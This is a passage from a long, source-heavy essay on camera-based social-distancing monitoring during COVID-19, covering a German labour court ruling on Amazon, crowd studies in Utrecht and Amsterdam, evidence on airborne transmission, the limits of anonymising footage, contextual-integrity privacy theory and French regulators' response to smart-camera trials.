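Monitoring can be harder for employees to avoid than for shoppers, because avoiding it may mean giving up a wage. Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American research and campaign group, told CNN that people who had to return to work to make a living had no real choice about being monitored. Winters also feared that monitoring would make workers responsible for safety when employers could do more by varying work schedules. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted employers to find out how staff felt before installing anything.

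In Germany, a works council, which employees elect to represent them, must agree before an employer introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour. On 24 April 2020, the labour court in Wesel applied this rule to distance monitoring. Loschelder's *Newsletter Arbeitsrecht Juni 2020* (2020) describes the case without naming the employer, but *Sixty-eight Amazon workers fall ill with COVID-19 at Winsen, Germany warehouse* (Arens, 2020) identifies it as Amazon, at its warehouse in Rheinberg.

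The company already had security cameras, which the works council had approved in 2013. The company began taking still images from the video at regular intervals and sending them to servers abroad, where software anonymised them. It then used the images to check whether employees were staying two metres apart. The works council repeatedly asked the company to stop, without success, and went to court.

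The court partly agreed with the works council. The 2013 agreement did not cover sending images abroad to measure distances, so the company needed new consent. Anonymizing the images did not remove this requirement, because the company could not rule out that identifiable pictures had left the building first. The court also ruled that the pandemic did not excuse the company, because an employer could bypass the works council only in an acute emergency, and the continuing spread of the virus did not by itself put the warehouse in acute danger.

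The ruling did not ban distance monitoring, and a works council could still agree to it. Arens, writing for the World Socialist Web Site, was unimpressed for this reason and pointed out that the council had originally accepted the cameras. A worker who objected would still have been filmed. But a council can set conditions that an employee could hardly negotiate alone, such as allowing daily totals but no clips.

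In Italy, unions helped secure an agreement with Amazon that guaranteed at least two metres between workers by changing schedules and workstations, according to Amnesty International's *It is time for Amazon to respect workers’ right to unionize* (2020). In France, a court ordered Amazon to assess the risks of the virus together with employees' representatives, and unions then helped obtain schedules that made distancing easier.

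## Did watching distances help against the virus?

A distance-monitoring system could prevent infections only if several things happened in turn. The system had to measure distances correctly, which many did only roughly. The people who saw a warning, or the managers who read a report, then had to act on it. Their actions had to reduce the time people spent close together, and that reduction had to lower the number of infections.

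Researchers learned a good deal from cameras about how people kept their distance in 2020, but much less about whether the cameras made anyone stand farther apart. The evidence on infections comes from studies that did not involve cameras.

### Cameras as a way to study behaviour

Some of the most precise measurements come from Utrecht Central, the busiest railway station in the Netherlands. Nineteen sensors above platform 3 had recorded passengers' positions since 2017, ten times a second and to within about 10 centimetres. In *Monitoring physical distancing for crowd management* (2020), Pouw, Toschi and colleagues used these recordings to study the 1.5-metre rule.

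The researchers first had to separate companions from strangers using only people's paths. For every pair of passengers, their software added up the time spent at each distance, in half-metre steps. It counted two people as companions if they were within 1.5 metres of each other for more than 90% of the time each of them was on the platform, and within one metre for more than 40%. Two friends who wait ten minutes for a train therefore count as companions only if they stay within 1.5 metres for more than nine minutes and within one metre for more than four.

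This is a much better test than Rezaei and Azarmi's five-second test, because strangers rarely arrive, wait and leave together. It still cannot distinguish a married couple from two colleagues, and it counts a father as a stranger if he walks off for a few minutes to look at the timetable.

Pouw and colleagues then calculated how long the average passenger spent within a given distance of strangers. After correcting for a timetable change, they found that this exposure time rose by a factor of 3.5 between late April and late June 2020, partly because more people were travelling again. But exposure grew about twice as much as passenger numbers, so people were either taking less care or finding it harder to keep apart.

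For *Social distancing compliance* (2021), Hoeben, Bernasco and colleagues had a person watch 54 five-minute clips from three street cameras in Amsterdam, recorded on 18 days between 29 February and 2 May 2020. The number of distancing breaches between people from different households fell between 7 and 21 March, before the government introduced fines on 23 March. It started rising again in early April.

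Hoeben and colleagues concluded that compliance was short-lived. Their figures only partly support this, because they counted breaches rather than the share of people involved. The streets were also getting busier, so some of the increase in breaches would have happened even if everyone had remained equally careful. However, there were also more breaches on days when people in Amsterdam spent more time away from home, even after the researchers allowed for the number of people in view. This suggests that willingness to follow the rules mattered too.

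Liebst, Bernasco and colleagues (2025), in *Association Between Social Distancing Compliance and Public Place Crowding*, later used software to analyse a far larger collection of Amsterdam footage. Its 56,429 still frames, from 49 cameras, contained 539,127 people, of whom 44% were within 1.5 metres of somebody else. In frames with 30 people, the figure was around 60%. If 30 people were scattered at random over the 650 square metres that an average camera covered, it would be about 27%. Much of the difference is probably due to couples and families, whom the software did not exclude.

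*Analyzing Worldwide Social Distancing through Large-Scale Computer Vision* (Ghodgaonkar, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) was the widest survey. It used 10.4 million images collected from 11,140 public webcams between April and August 2020, and reported trends for 15 countries. For example, activity clearly increased in France after the lockdown ended on 11 May, but the United States had no clear national pattern.

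Ghodgaonkar and colleagues' distance measurements are less useful. Their software assumed that everybody was 5.4 feet tall and used people's height in the image to estimate the distance between them. But the formula as published inverts the conversion to six feet, so it reports pairs closer than about 4.9 feet. They also suggested that such data could give early warning of another wave of infections, but did not compare it with infection figures.

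The software did not warn the people on camera in any of the four studies. The results show that people can change their behaviour quickly without a warning, and that the change may not last.

### Did anyone move apart because of a camera?

An employer could have tested whether warnings made people stand farther apart by switching a warning screen on and off in alternate weeks while the camera kept measuring. This would have cost little, since the same equipment could give the warnings and record their effect. Neither Amazon nor Singapore's parks agency appears to have published such measurements. Amazon reported that employees liked its screen, but this does not show that they stood farther apart.

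*Effectiveness of social distancing measures and lockdowns for reducing transmission of COVID-19* (Murphy, Lim and colleagues, 2023) reviews 338 studies of distancing measures outside health care. It discusses no comparison between places with and without distance-monitoring cameras. It does describe a test of temperature screening, which vendors often sold to the same customers as the cameras. At 20 multinational companies, screening alone rarely detected a case, and it missed about 2,000 workers who were diagnosed with COVID-19 during the study.

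A screen might work because people misjudge distances even when they try to get them right, as the Brisbane experiment showed, and immediate feedback could correct those mistakes. But a warning is less useful to a worker who already knows that a colleague is too close but has no room to move. The effect might also wear off after a few weeks, as the effect of the distancing rule seems to have done in Amsterdam.

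There is better evidence that managers responded to the data. Transport for London said that distance data had helped it decide where to change streets. It is unclear how much its wider pavements kept people apart, because Walsh and colleagues did not compare them with pavements that had not been widened.

Utrecht provides a clearer example of a change that reduced close contact. On 2 June 2020, the number of trains a day increased by a factor of about 1.7, which spread passengers out over the day. Exposure time fell, then began rising again the following week. Pouw and colleagues do not suggest that the sensors prompted the new timetable, so the drop is evidence for running more trains, and only indirectly for measuring distances.

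### What distance stands for

When an infected person coughs, sneezes or talks, large droplets fall to the ground nearby, so somebody standing farther away should receive fewer of them and take in less virus. *Social Intervention by the Numbers* traces the WHO's one-metre rule to the 19th century, when Professor C. Flügge in Breslau placed plates at various distances to measure how far such droplets travelled. Bazant and Bush (2021) write in *A guideline to limit indoor airborne transmission of COVID-19* that the largest drops from a cough or sneeze can travel at most about six feet.

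Smaller droplets stay in the air longer and travel farther. *Biological fluid dynamics of airborne COVID-19 infection* compared models and experiments on how far exhaled droplets travel. The estimates varied widely, but all exceeded one metre, and the review found no scientific support for assuming that one metre was enough to protect people.

The main evidence that keeping a metre apart helps is a WHO-funded review in The Lancet. *Physical distancing, face masks, and eye protection to prevent person-to-person transmission* (Chu, Akl and colleagues, 2020) combined studies of COVID-19 and two related diseases, SARS and MERS. It estimated that 12.8% of people who came within a metre of an infected person caught the virus, compared with 2.6% of those who stayed farther away. The protective effect roughly doubled with each additional metre.

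The 2.6% comes from an adjusted odds ratio of 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.38. Odds are the chance of being infected divided by the chance of not being infected. The 12.8% risk at close range means odds of 0.147, and multiplying this by 0.18 gives 0.026, or a risk of about 2.6%. At the ends of the interval, the risk would be 1.3% or 5.3%, both less than half the risk at close range.

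Chu and colleagues found no randomised trials and rated the certainty of this evidence as moderate. Most of the studies they combined concerned SARS or MERS and took place in health care, where a nurse may spend a long time beside a sick patient. Many relied on people's memories of how close they had been, and some compared direct physical contact with no contact, which is little help in comparing one metre with two.

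The figures therefore can't be applied directly to a pavement, where most people are not infected and few stay close for long. Suppose one person in 100 is infectious and a camera system prevents 1,000 close contacts. About 20 of those contacts would have involved an infectious person, since either of the two people could be infectious. Even if each contact was as risky as those in the review, preventing them would avert about two infections. It would avert far fewer if most were people walking past each other.

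A British survey is sometimes more relevant, because governments wanted fewer contacts of any kind. In *Quantifying the impact of physical distance measures on the transmission of COVID-19*, adults reported an average of 2.8 contacts a day just after the lockdown began, compared with 10.8 in normal times. The researchers estimated that this drop would reduce the number of people each case infected from 2.6 to 0.62, enough to make the epidemic shrink. But contacts fell because people stayed at home, so the survey does not estimate the effect of people meeting as often as before while standing a little farther apart.

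### Time and air

The distance rule works least well indoors, where small droplets can build up in the air. At a two-and-a-half-hour choir practice in Washington State in March 2020, 53 of the 61 people caught the virus, and they cannot all have been within six feet of the first case. On a two-hour bus journey in Ningbo, China, 23 of 68 passengers became infected, and where they sat in relation to the infected passenger made no apparent difference. By contrast, a study of 7,324 early cases in China found only one transmission outdoors.

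Bazant and Bush, who cite these cases, modelled a room where the air is well mixed, so that the virus is equally concentrated everywhere. In such a room, a person is no safer from airborne virus at 60 feet than at six. Once the concentration has levelled off, and if nobody wears a mask, the risk per hour for each person sharing the room with one infected person is approximately

risk per hour = B² × C × s / (λ × V)

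B is the amount of air each person breathes in an hour, C is the number of infectious doses in a cubic metre of the infected person's breath, and s corrects for how susceptible the others are. V is the volume of the room, and λ is the rate at which ventilation and the virus's natural decay clear the air. The formula does not include the distance between people.

In one hypothetical case, an infected person has been working quietly all morning in a closed office of 50 cubic metres, and a colleague then sits three metres away for an hour. A camera would record no breach at that distance. With Bazant and Bush's values for quiet breathing and working-age adults, B is 0.5, C is 30 and s is 0.68. With the windows closed, λ is about 0.64. The formula gives 0.16, which means a risk of about one in seven. Mechanical ventilation that changes the air eight times an hour would reduce the risk to about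 one in 80.

If the same two people walked towards each other outdoors and passed one metre apart, they would be within 1.5 metres of each other for about 0.8 seconds at normal walking speed, and the camera would record a breach. Even if the colleague inhaled only the infected person's undiluted breath during that time, the same values would give a risk of about 0.2%. Outdoor air dilutes the breath, so the real risk would be much lower, unless the infected person coughed at that moment.

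C is uncertain because Bazant and Bush estimated it from a few outbreaks and it varies greatly between people and activities. But C appears in both calculations, so changing it would raise or lower both risks by about the same factor, and the hour in the office would still be far more dangerous.

The assumption of well-mixed air matters more, because breath is most concentrated right in front of the person exhaling it. Bazant and Bush acknowledge that this can add considerable risk when people are not wearing masks. Keeping a distance therefore helps indoors, especially during a conversation, but it cannot make a badly ventilated room safe for a whole day.

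They also applied their model to an American classroom of 900 square feet, which could hold 25 people spaced six feet apart. But to keep the chance of a single transmission at 10%, according to the model, 20 people without masks could stay only 1.2 hours after an infected person enters if there is no mechanical ventilation, and 7.2 hours if there is. A distance monitor would detect no violations all day if everyone stayed at a well-spaced desk.

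Monitoring systems could also raise an alarm for contacts that posed little risk. For *How common are high-risk coronavirus contacts?*, Appelman, Liebst and Lindegaard (2022) used video to observe 7,813 people in busy outdoor places in Amsterdam. Not counting those who had arrived together, 78% came within 1.5 metres of somebody. Only 20 people, or 0.26%, had a high-risk contact as the WHO defined it, which meant touching someone or spending at least 15 minutes face to face within a metre. A system that flagged every breach of the 1.5-metre distance would have flagged about 300 people for each one with a high-risk contact.

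That ratio is probably too high. Appelman and colleagues watched each person for two minutes at most, so they had almost no chance of detecting a 15-minute conversation, and they did not know whether anyone was infected. Still, 14 of the 20 high-risk contacts were between people who seemed to know each other, such as two men who met on a shopping street, shook hands and bumped fists. Loudspeaker messages telling strangers to spread out would not have addressed those contacts.

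Software could at least have ignored the shortest contacts. In the busiest moments on the Utrecht platform on 12 June 2020, up to 80% of passengers came within 1.5 metres of a stranger. When each person had at least five square metres of space, only about 11% spent more than 30 seconds that close. Some workplace systems set a minimum contact time, but that does not account for ventilation.

### Later reviews of the rule

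Murphy and colleagues wrote their review for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. Walport's *Executive Summary to the Royal Society report* (2023) introduces it and five reviews of other measures against the virus. Most of the evidence on distancing was of low or very low certainty, but there was a lot of it, and it suggested that strict measures such as stay-at-home orders had reduced transmission substantially.

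The review provides much less support for a particular distance. It includes 34 studies of "physical distancing", and 33 found a benefit, but most looked at packages of measures that could include closing schools or banning gatherings. Only one examined the distance between individuals. It compared Massachusetts schools that required at least three feet between students with schools that required at least six, and found no additional benefit from the larger distance. Murphy and colleagues thought the study was probably too small to detect a difference.

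The official UK Covid-19 Inquiry judged in its *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, released in November 2025, that some of England's measures in autumn 2020 were unlikely to be effective, such as the "rule of six", which limited the size of gatherings, and the system of regional tiers.

The inquiry's report on health care followed on 19 March 2026. As quoted in Long Covid Advocacy's *COVID-19 Inquiry confirms airborne transmission and recognises Long Covid* (2026), the report called the initial guidance on preventing infection "flawed" because the guidance assumed that the virus spread by contact and did not properly consider airborne spread. The report's first recommendation, as listed by Patient Safety Learning, includes taking a cautious approach to transmission risk in future.

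Neither finding settles whether the two-metre rule worked. But the criticism of the health-care guidance also applies to distance monitoring, because a system that measures only the distance between people doesn't account for the air they share.

### Redesigning crowded places and limiting entry

The best argument for these systems is that managers could use them to find where people bunch together, then move a queue, widen a passage or let fewer people in. This doesn't require anyone to notice and obey an alarm, and a system that misjudges some distances can still identify the most crowded part of a building.

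One passenger on the Utrecht platform shows why this is useful. The software classed this person as a repeat offender for coming too close to 28 others, but the passenger had been waiting beside the escalator, where people kept walking past. Pouw and colleagues concluded that the waiting spot was the problem and that the station should stop people from waiting there. A warning or a fine would not have solved this, because the next person to stand there would also have been too close to people walking past.

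A head count is nearly enough for limiting entry, though, as Bernasco and colleagues' pictures from Amsterdam suggested. In the footage that Liebst and colleagues analysed, the number of people in view accounted for 80% of the variation in the number who were too close to someone. Part of this is arithmetic, since a frame showing five people cannot contain ten in breach. But a manager deciding when to stop letting people in can rely on the relationship whatever its cause. Hoeben and colleagues also recommended limiting the number of people in a place, partly because it is easier to tell when a place is too crowded than to detect every breach.

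Bazant and Bush's findings about indoor air are also a reason to count people rather than measure distances. Their guideline limits the number of people in a room multiplied by the time they spend there. Letting in half as many people reduces both close encounters and the number who can catch the virus from the air, while spreading the same number out reduces only close encounters. An employer who used distance data to rearrange the desks might improve the distance figures but leave the risk of airborne infection almost unchanged. Opening the windows would lower that risk without affecting the distance figures.

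Distance measurements are most useful for finding problem spots that a head count would miss, such as the one beside the escalator. But a station manager could get much of this benefit from a study lasting a few weeks, repeated when the layout or timetable changes. Finding problem spots is therefore a weaker reason to monitor everyone continuously, and an even weaker reason to keep clips of individual workers. Regulators who had to decide whether such monitoring was necessary had little evidence that it prevented infections.

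## What privacy is lost when nobody is identified?

Social distancing software represented people as dots and counted the short gaps between them. It needed no names and stored no faces, so developers answered privacy complaints by arguing that it intruded less than a phone app that goes everywhere with its user.

Cristani and colleagues made the most careful version of this argument. They accepted that footage can identify people, and that attackers could break into the video connection or the server holding the recordings. They proposed on-device processing, in which a computer inside or beside the camera analyses the images and sends out only numbers. They then compared cameras with phone location data, which can identify people even after names are removed. They cited research in which four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of the people in a database of 1.5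 million phone users.

The comparison is partly fair. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) tested the same weakness on the movements of 100,000 people in Japan. One known point was enough to single out about 13% of them, and two were enough for about 97%. But a single camera that gives people a new number whenever they enter the picture records only a short path in one place. About 20 people were in view at any moment on the Oxford street, so somebody who knew that a colleague was there at a particular second would still have about 20 paths to choose from.

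But Cristani and colleagues chose a comparison that favored cameras, since Apple and Google's contact-tracing system collected no locations at all. Cristani and colleagues also counted it as an advantage that cameras are "mostly non-collaborative", meaning that people don't have to do anything or hand over any details. That also makes cameras hard to refuse. People can decline to install an app, but to avoid a camera they have to take another street, whatever legal right to object they may have.

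### Every number starts as an image

Software must capture a picture of two people to measure the distance between them. If the camera itself analyses the picture and deletes it within a fraction of a second, there is no archive for a thief to steal or a guard to browse, and the intrusion is small for most passers-by.

Many systems ran on existing security cameras, though, so the owner could keep recording regardless of what the vendor promised about its own program. It also matters when images are anonymised. Amazon's pictures from Rheinberg went abroad before software anonymised them. A promise that "no faces are stored" gives little protection unless it covers every copy of the image, including those made before the distance software receives it.

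### Clothes, gait and routine

Blurring faces was a popular safeguard. It stops a stranger from recognising someone in a leaked picture, but does much less to stop software from following a person from camera to camera. Dietlmeier, Antony and colleagues (2020), in *How important are faces for person re-identification?*, blurred the faces in five collections of pedestrian images and ran six programs that search for pictures of the same person taken by another camera. The top search result showed the right person 66.69% of the time on average before blurring and 65.45% afterwards. Retraining the programs on blurred pictures raised the figure to 66.25%.

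The face detector missed about one face in ten in some of the collections, but that is too few to explain such a small drop. The programs hardly relied on faces, because many of the pictures were small or showed people from the side or behind, as security footage often does. Dietlmeier and colleagues welcomed the result because researchers could blur the faces in their image collections and still use them to develop re-identification software. But the result is bad for the people in the pictures, because blurring their faces does little to stop the software from re-identifying them.

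*A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire* (2024) later found that a program using the whole body did better than one using only the face, and that combining the two made the results slightly worse.

Blurring is also weak protection against anyone who already knows the person. *Pixelation is NOT Done in Videos Yet* (2019) describes an experiment in which viewers still recognised some famous people whose faces researchers had blurred or pixelated, and recognised them better in moving clips than in stills. A supervisor who sees the same 30 people every day has even more cues, such as a limp or a green jacket.

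Newer methods replace the whole person, as in *StablePrivacy* (2026), where Bharadwaj, Danier and colleagues swap everyone in a video for a computer-generated figure in the same pose. The new figures still reveal some information about the type and colour of the original clothing, and the researchers acknowledge that re-identification software exploits such cues. *MIRAGE* (2026), which describes a privacy system for smart glasses, adds that a person's movements can remain recognisable after their appearance has changed. Anonymisation can also be reversible, and *Learnable Privacy-Preserving Anonymization for Pedestrian Images* (2022) proposes pictures that authorised users can turn back into the originals.

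Zhang and Zhao (2025) conclude in *More effort is needed to protect pedestrian privacy* that existing protections either fail to protect pedestrians or make the data less useful. A distance monitor can mostly avoid this dilemma because it needs only people's positions and can discard the images. But tracking software such as DeepSORT also keeps a description of each person's appearance. This does little harm if the operator deletes the description when the person leaves the camera's view. An operator who keeps the descriptions and compares them across cameras, however, joins each person's short paths into the kind of location record that Cristani and colleagues warned about.

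Publishing only totals, known as aggregation, gives stronger protection, provided the groups are large enough. A report of one distancing breach on a shopping street with hundreds of people identifies nobody, but the same report about a night shift of two identifies both workers. With three workers on the shift, there are three possible pairs, so each worker has a two-thirds chance of having been involved, and a manager who knows who was on a break can probably work out which two it was.

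*Trajectory Recovery From Ash* (2017) showed that individual paths could be recovered even from phone data released only as totals, because people's routines are regular and differ from one another. That attack needs data from many places over several days, which an hourly count from one street camera doesn't provide. A network of cameras covering an entire office might come closer.

### Families, friends and being watched

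Software that tries not to raise false alarms about families has to guess who belongs to one. Cristani and colleagues recognised that this information is sensitive and wanted it to stay inside the camera. It can stay there if the camera uses the guess only to suppress an alarm, but not if the guess appears on a screen, as it does in Rezaei and Azarmi's system, which marks couples in yellow. Two colleagues who often walk to lunch together may not want their supervisor to see them marked as a couple, especially if they are in a relationship.

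Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by not trying to recognise groups. They suggested that even people in close relationships should perhaps keep their distance in public. Their approach avoids inspecting family relationships, but it counts a breach every time a mother takes her child's hand. There is no obvious way for a camera-based system to reduce both false alarms and prying, because the software has to examine people's relationships before it can exempt a family.

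Another objection is that people behave differently when they know they are on camera. A distance monitor is partly meant to change behavior, but Cristani and colleagues warned that applying the distancing rule blindly would eliminate all interactions that normally happen at close range, including those between children and relatives.

Nobody knows how much ordinary conversation the cameras discouraged. The worry is most serious when the conversation is sensitive. The software doesn't distinguish two warehouse workers discussing a union in the canteen from any other pair who have stopped to talk, but the workers might still move apart or change the subject. Deleting the images wouldn't prevent this, because the workers can't tell by looking at a camera whether it stores images.

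### A new task for the same camera

The owner of a smart camera can usually install new software on it without changing the hardware or telling the people it films. Cristani and colleagues listed uses for distance measurement after the pandemic. They noted that avoiding other people can be a symptom of depression, that irregular closeness to a parent can be a sign of insecure attachment in a child, and that people with an unconscious bias may stand farther away from those they are biased against. Distance measurements might also help surveillance systems detect an assault.

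They presented these as benefits, and some could be. But the list also undermines the idea that dots are harmless. If the distances between people can help diagnose depression, then a record of how far one employee stands from the others is sensitive information about that employee. It is still sensitive after the face is deleted if the manager knows whose dot it is.

Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, made a similar point about online companies that call their records anonymous. Such a company may not know a customer's name, but it can recognise the same customer again and decide which offers to show them. Anonymity makes it harder for outsiders to find the customer but doesn't limit how the company treats them. The same is true of a worker who is recorded only as number 14 but can still be given a warning.

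### Privacy as appropriate flow

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) treats privacy as more than secrecy, which helps explain what people can lose on a public street, where everybody can already see them. In this theory, every setting has norms about what information people share and where it may go next, and surveillance violates privacy when it breaks those norms. For example, patients expect to discuss their physical condition with a doctor, but not their salary, as *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) explains. Public places have norms too. Passers-by expect strangers to glance at them, but not to follow them while taking measurements and notes.

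In June 2020, Nissenbaum presented the theory of contextual integrity to a committee that advises the US government on health data. In *Understanding privacy through the lens of contextual integrity*, Nissenbaum (2020) described each flow of information by five features: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is and the terms on which it is passed on. The analyst compares the new flow with established norms, then judges whether it serves people's interests, society's values and the purposes of the setting.

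Here is how three uses of the same factory camera might look:

| | Security video | Daily total | Clip of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| About whom | Anyone in the building | The workforce as a whole | Two workers |
| Sender | Camera operator | Camera operator | Camera operator |
| Recipient | Security guards | Site manager | Human resources department |
| Information | Images | Number of breaches in each area | Images, time and place |
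| Terms | Guards look at it after a theft | Manager uses it to change the layout | Department uses it to correct behaviour |

The daily total of distancing violations goes to a new recipient but reveals little about any one worker. The clip gives human resources, which handles dismissals, a reason to watch video that staff may have accepted as protection against theft. Workers have good grounds to object even though no face recognition is involved.

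A pandemic can justify a flow of information that would be wrong in normal times, and Nissenbaum wanted to know how each flow would promote health while minimising harm to individuals. A total of close contacts could plausibly do both if it leads a manager to move the packing tables. A clip of two workers that a manager watches a week later cannot undo their contact, and it helps protect others only if one of them has since tested positive. Nissenbaum called consent and anonymity "neither necessary nor sufficient", though helpful in reducing harm.

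In *More Than Just Privacy*, published in July 2020, Vitak and Zimmer applied the theory to contact-tracing apps. They judged Apple and Google's design acceptable at first sight because it collected no locations, sent nothing to a central database and limited who could see the data. But people had reacted badly to reports that governments wanted to track phones, because location data already being collected would go to a new recipient for long-term monitoring.

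A camera that sends out only a count resembles the design Vitak and Zimmer approved, though they did not discuss cameras. In their example, if an update lets a fitness tracker infer sexual activity from data it already collects, the kind of information has changed and the earlier judgement of the tracker no longer holds. A distance monitor would likewise need a fresh judgement if an update made it report who is talking to whom. Vitak and Zimmer also feared that accepting even the better apps would make more intrusive monitoring easier to justify later.

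Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, points out that anyone applying the theory to a new technology must first choose an older setting to compare it with, and predicts that the better-funded side would usually win that argument in court. An employer would compare a distance monitor to a safety officer walking round the factory, while a worker might compare it to a supervisor who writes everything down. Both comparisons are reasonable, but they lead to opposite conclusions. The theory is therefore better at showing what has changed than at settling whether the change is acceptable.

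### The airport system that shared no images

Researchers at Griffith University in Australia made one of the more ambitious attempts to build privacy into the equipment. In *Privacy-preserving AI-enabled video surveillance for social distancing*, Sugianto, Tjondronegoro and colleagues (2021) describe testing their system at an airport that had 6.5 million passengers a year before the pandemic. They used nine cameras, including three for detecting distancing breaches in the check-in area, the food court and a waiting area.

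A detector usually improves when it is trained on pictures from the place where it will work. Developers ordinarily collect these pictures on one central computer, but the Griffith team used federated learning instead. A computer near each camera trains its own copy of the detector on local images, then sends the central computer only the resulting changes to the numbers inside the neural network. The central computer uses these changes to improve the shared detector without receiving a picture of any passenger.

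Federated learning removes the need for a large central collection of passenger images, which thieves could steal or its owner could misuse. But it mainly protects the images used for training. It does not affect what airport staff do after the system notifies them of a breach. Griffith University also said that people could double-check the results, which would be hard to do without looking at the passengers. In the tests, two people compared the live video with the software's output. The university also presented it as a selling point that operators could add cameras and adjust the system "for other purposes".

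Sugianto and colleagues used checklists to make sure the design met their criteria for responsible AI. The checklists are useful, but they don't show how much an attacker could learn. Baldassini, Pistolesi and Lazzerini (2025) argue in *Don't call it privacy-preserving or human-centric pose estimation* that developers should not call posture-detection software privacy-preserving unless they have measured the privacy it provides. The same standard would be reasonable for distance monitors.

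### Four rules, and nobody in charge

Yang and colleagues went further than most developers and built their system around four ethical rules:

- The system never records or caches data.
- Warnings do not target individuals.
- No human supervisor takes part in detecting breaches or giving warnings.
- The code is open for anyone to inspect.

The ban on recording prevents later misuse, deliberate or accidental. When two people stand too close, the system gives a mild signal in all directions instead of singling them out. This spares them embarrassment in a busy station, but if they are the only people in a corridor, the signal is obviously for them.

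The ban on supervisors is more debatable. Yang and colleagues wanted to prevent discrimination, and a guard watching a screen might well pay more attention to teenagers or to people of one ethnic group. They conceded that a detector is fair only if its training data is fair. If theirs missed wheelchair users more often than other people, nobody would have a reason to notice, because the system has no records and no observer.

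Without a guard, people also have nobody to complain to on the spot, and because recording is banned, they have no evidence. This hardly matters when the only consequence is a soft chime, but it matters more when the system advises people not to enter a place that is too full. Whoever chose the distance, the occupancy limit and the location remains responsible for those choices, even if no one is watching the screen.

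Publishing the code helps only partly, because an outsider can read the program but cannot tell whether a given camera is running it, or with which settings.

Yang and colleagues were right to keep people from supervising the crowd, but somebody needs to be accountable for the system. An operator could name that person and have them test the system regularly with volunteers standing at measured distances, including children and wheelchair users. The operator could also publish the error rates and keep a log of software changes. None of this requires a guard to watch the public or the system to store pictures of passers-by.

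Punn and colleagues made nearly the opposite choice. Their system saves the frames in which it detects a breach, with the time, "for future analysis". It therefore keeps pictures of the people it flags as standing too close, including those it flags by mistake. They discuss privacy in only one sentence near the end of the paper, where they suggest getting prior consent, hiding people's identities and being open about how a limited group of people uses the results. These suggestions are sensible, but the system as described includes none of them.

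### Where design stops

Design can remove the harms that depend on storing or transmitting images. Nobody can steal, replay or search footage that no longer exists, and a camera with too low a resolution to show faces limits future uses more firmly than a setting the owner can reverse. Design can also prevent some guesses about people's private lives, if the developer accepts more false alarms.

The camera's design cannot determine what a manager does with an accurate number. Vitak and Zimmer recommended limits on use, prompt deletion, and transparency and accountability for contact-tracing apps, and a distance monitor needs much the same. An employer could agree not to discipline anyone for a recorded breach, to consult staff before installing new software, and to switch the system off on a fixed date. No camera setting can guarantee any of that, because the employer controls the settings.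 Even the purely technical promises depend on an outsider with the right to inspect the equipment, since the people under a camera cannot tell whether it deletes its images.

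## What did regulators and courts decide in 2020 and 2021?

France tested the legality of pandemic cameras most fully. Between May 2020 and March 2021, its data-protection authority, CNIL, and its highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, examined software that counted face masks, thermal cameras and police drones used to find gatherings. None of the court cases concerned distance-monitoring software, but their reasoning applies to much of it.

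Much depended on how European Union (EU) law defines the processing of personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers automated processing, which includes almost anything an operator does with the data, such as collecting, viewing, sending or deleting it. A separate EU directive covers police work and uses the same definitions. An operator who processes personal data needs a legal basis, must respect people's rights and must keep the intrusion necessary and proportionate. These rules don't apply to an operator who processes no personal data, so vendors had good reason to insist that their cameras produced only statistics.

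In *Point d'étape sur les activités de la CNIL*, a progress report on the regulator's work during the pandemic, Peugeot (2020) framed necessity and proportionality as questions of how useful the system is for public health and whether there is a less intrusive way to get the same result.

### The trials in Cannes and Paris

On 25 April 2020, the French start-up Datakalab began using cameras at markets in Cannes to check whether people wore masks and kept their distance. On 6 May, it started a second trial with six cameras at Châtelet-Les Halles, a large station in central Paris, this time checking only for masks. Its software ran on chips added to existing security cameras. It counted the people wearing masks every 15 minutes and sent the authorities only the totals.

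Bloomberg News' *Paris Tests Face-Mask Recognition Software on Metro Riders* (2020) reported that the Paris trial was to last three months, in a station that about 33 million passengers normally used each year. Masks became compulsory on public transport on 11 May, five days after the trial began.

RATP, the Paris transport operator, suspended the trial on 12 June, after about five weeks. CNIL published a warning about smart cameras five days later.

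One account's claim that CNIL at first found Datakalab's anonymisation sufficient is doubtful. In the trial's first week, Bloomberg News reported that the trial had already raised concerns at the privacy regulator, and Peugeot's discussion of smart cameras mentions no earlier approval. Even if someone at CNIL did call the anonymisation adequate, that would not have settled the matter, because the warning of 17 June was mainly about other problems.

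### The right to object

CNIL accepted that most of these cameras had a legitimate aim, but objected that no law provided for them. The French Internal Security Code regulates ordinary security cameras but had no rules for software that analyses their images. As a result, according to Peugeot, nobody outside the organisations installing smart cameras had properly debated whether they were useful.

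In its warning, CNIL said an operator would need a specific law or decree if its system used sensitive data, such as body temperature, or if people could not effectively object to it, which CNIL thought was often the case in public places. A distance monitor does not need health data, but people on a street or a station platform cannot effectively object to it.

Datakalab let people object by shaking their heads at the camera, which CNIL judged impractical. Passengers in a crowded station would have to know about the system, find the camera and shake their heads while in view. The software would also have to film and analyse them before it could recognise their objection.

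Excluding people who objected would have distorted the statistics. Suppose 900 of 1,000 passengers are wearing masks, and half of the other 100 object. The software would then count 900 masks among 950 people and report almost 95% instead of 90%. Objections would affect distance monitoring even more, because excluding one person removes every pair that includes them. If one person in ten objects, only about 81% of the pairs remain.

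Even with a law in place, CNIL expected operators to show that the monitoring was necessary and proportionate, keep data only briefly, anonymise it or at least remove direct identifiers, and avoid biometrics and the tracking of individuals. A distance monitor that gives everyone a temporary number could have trouble meeting the last condition, though CNIL may have meant systems that follow people for longer.

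These conditions reflected CNIL's broader concern that people need anonymity in public places to meet, demonstrate, worship and speak freely. It feared that the uncontrolled spread of smart cameras would make people feel watched and get them used to intrusive technology. CNIL offered no measurements to support this prediction, but its objections about the missing law and the right to refuse do not depend on it.

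CNIL acknowledged that basic problems with the mask cameras had come to light only after organisations started using them. Under the GDPR, organisations are supposed to check their own compliance, and Peugeot concluded that the crisis had shown the limits of this approach.

### Police drones over Paris

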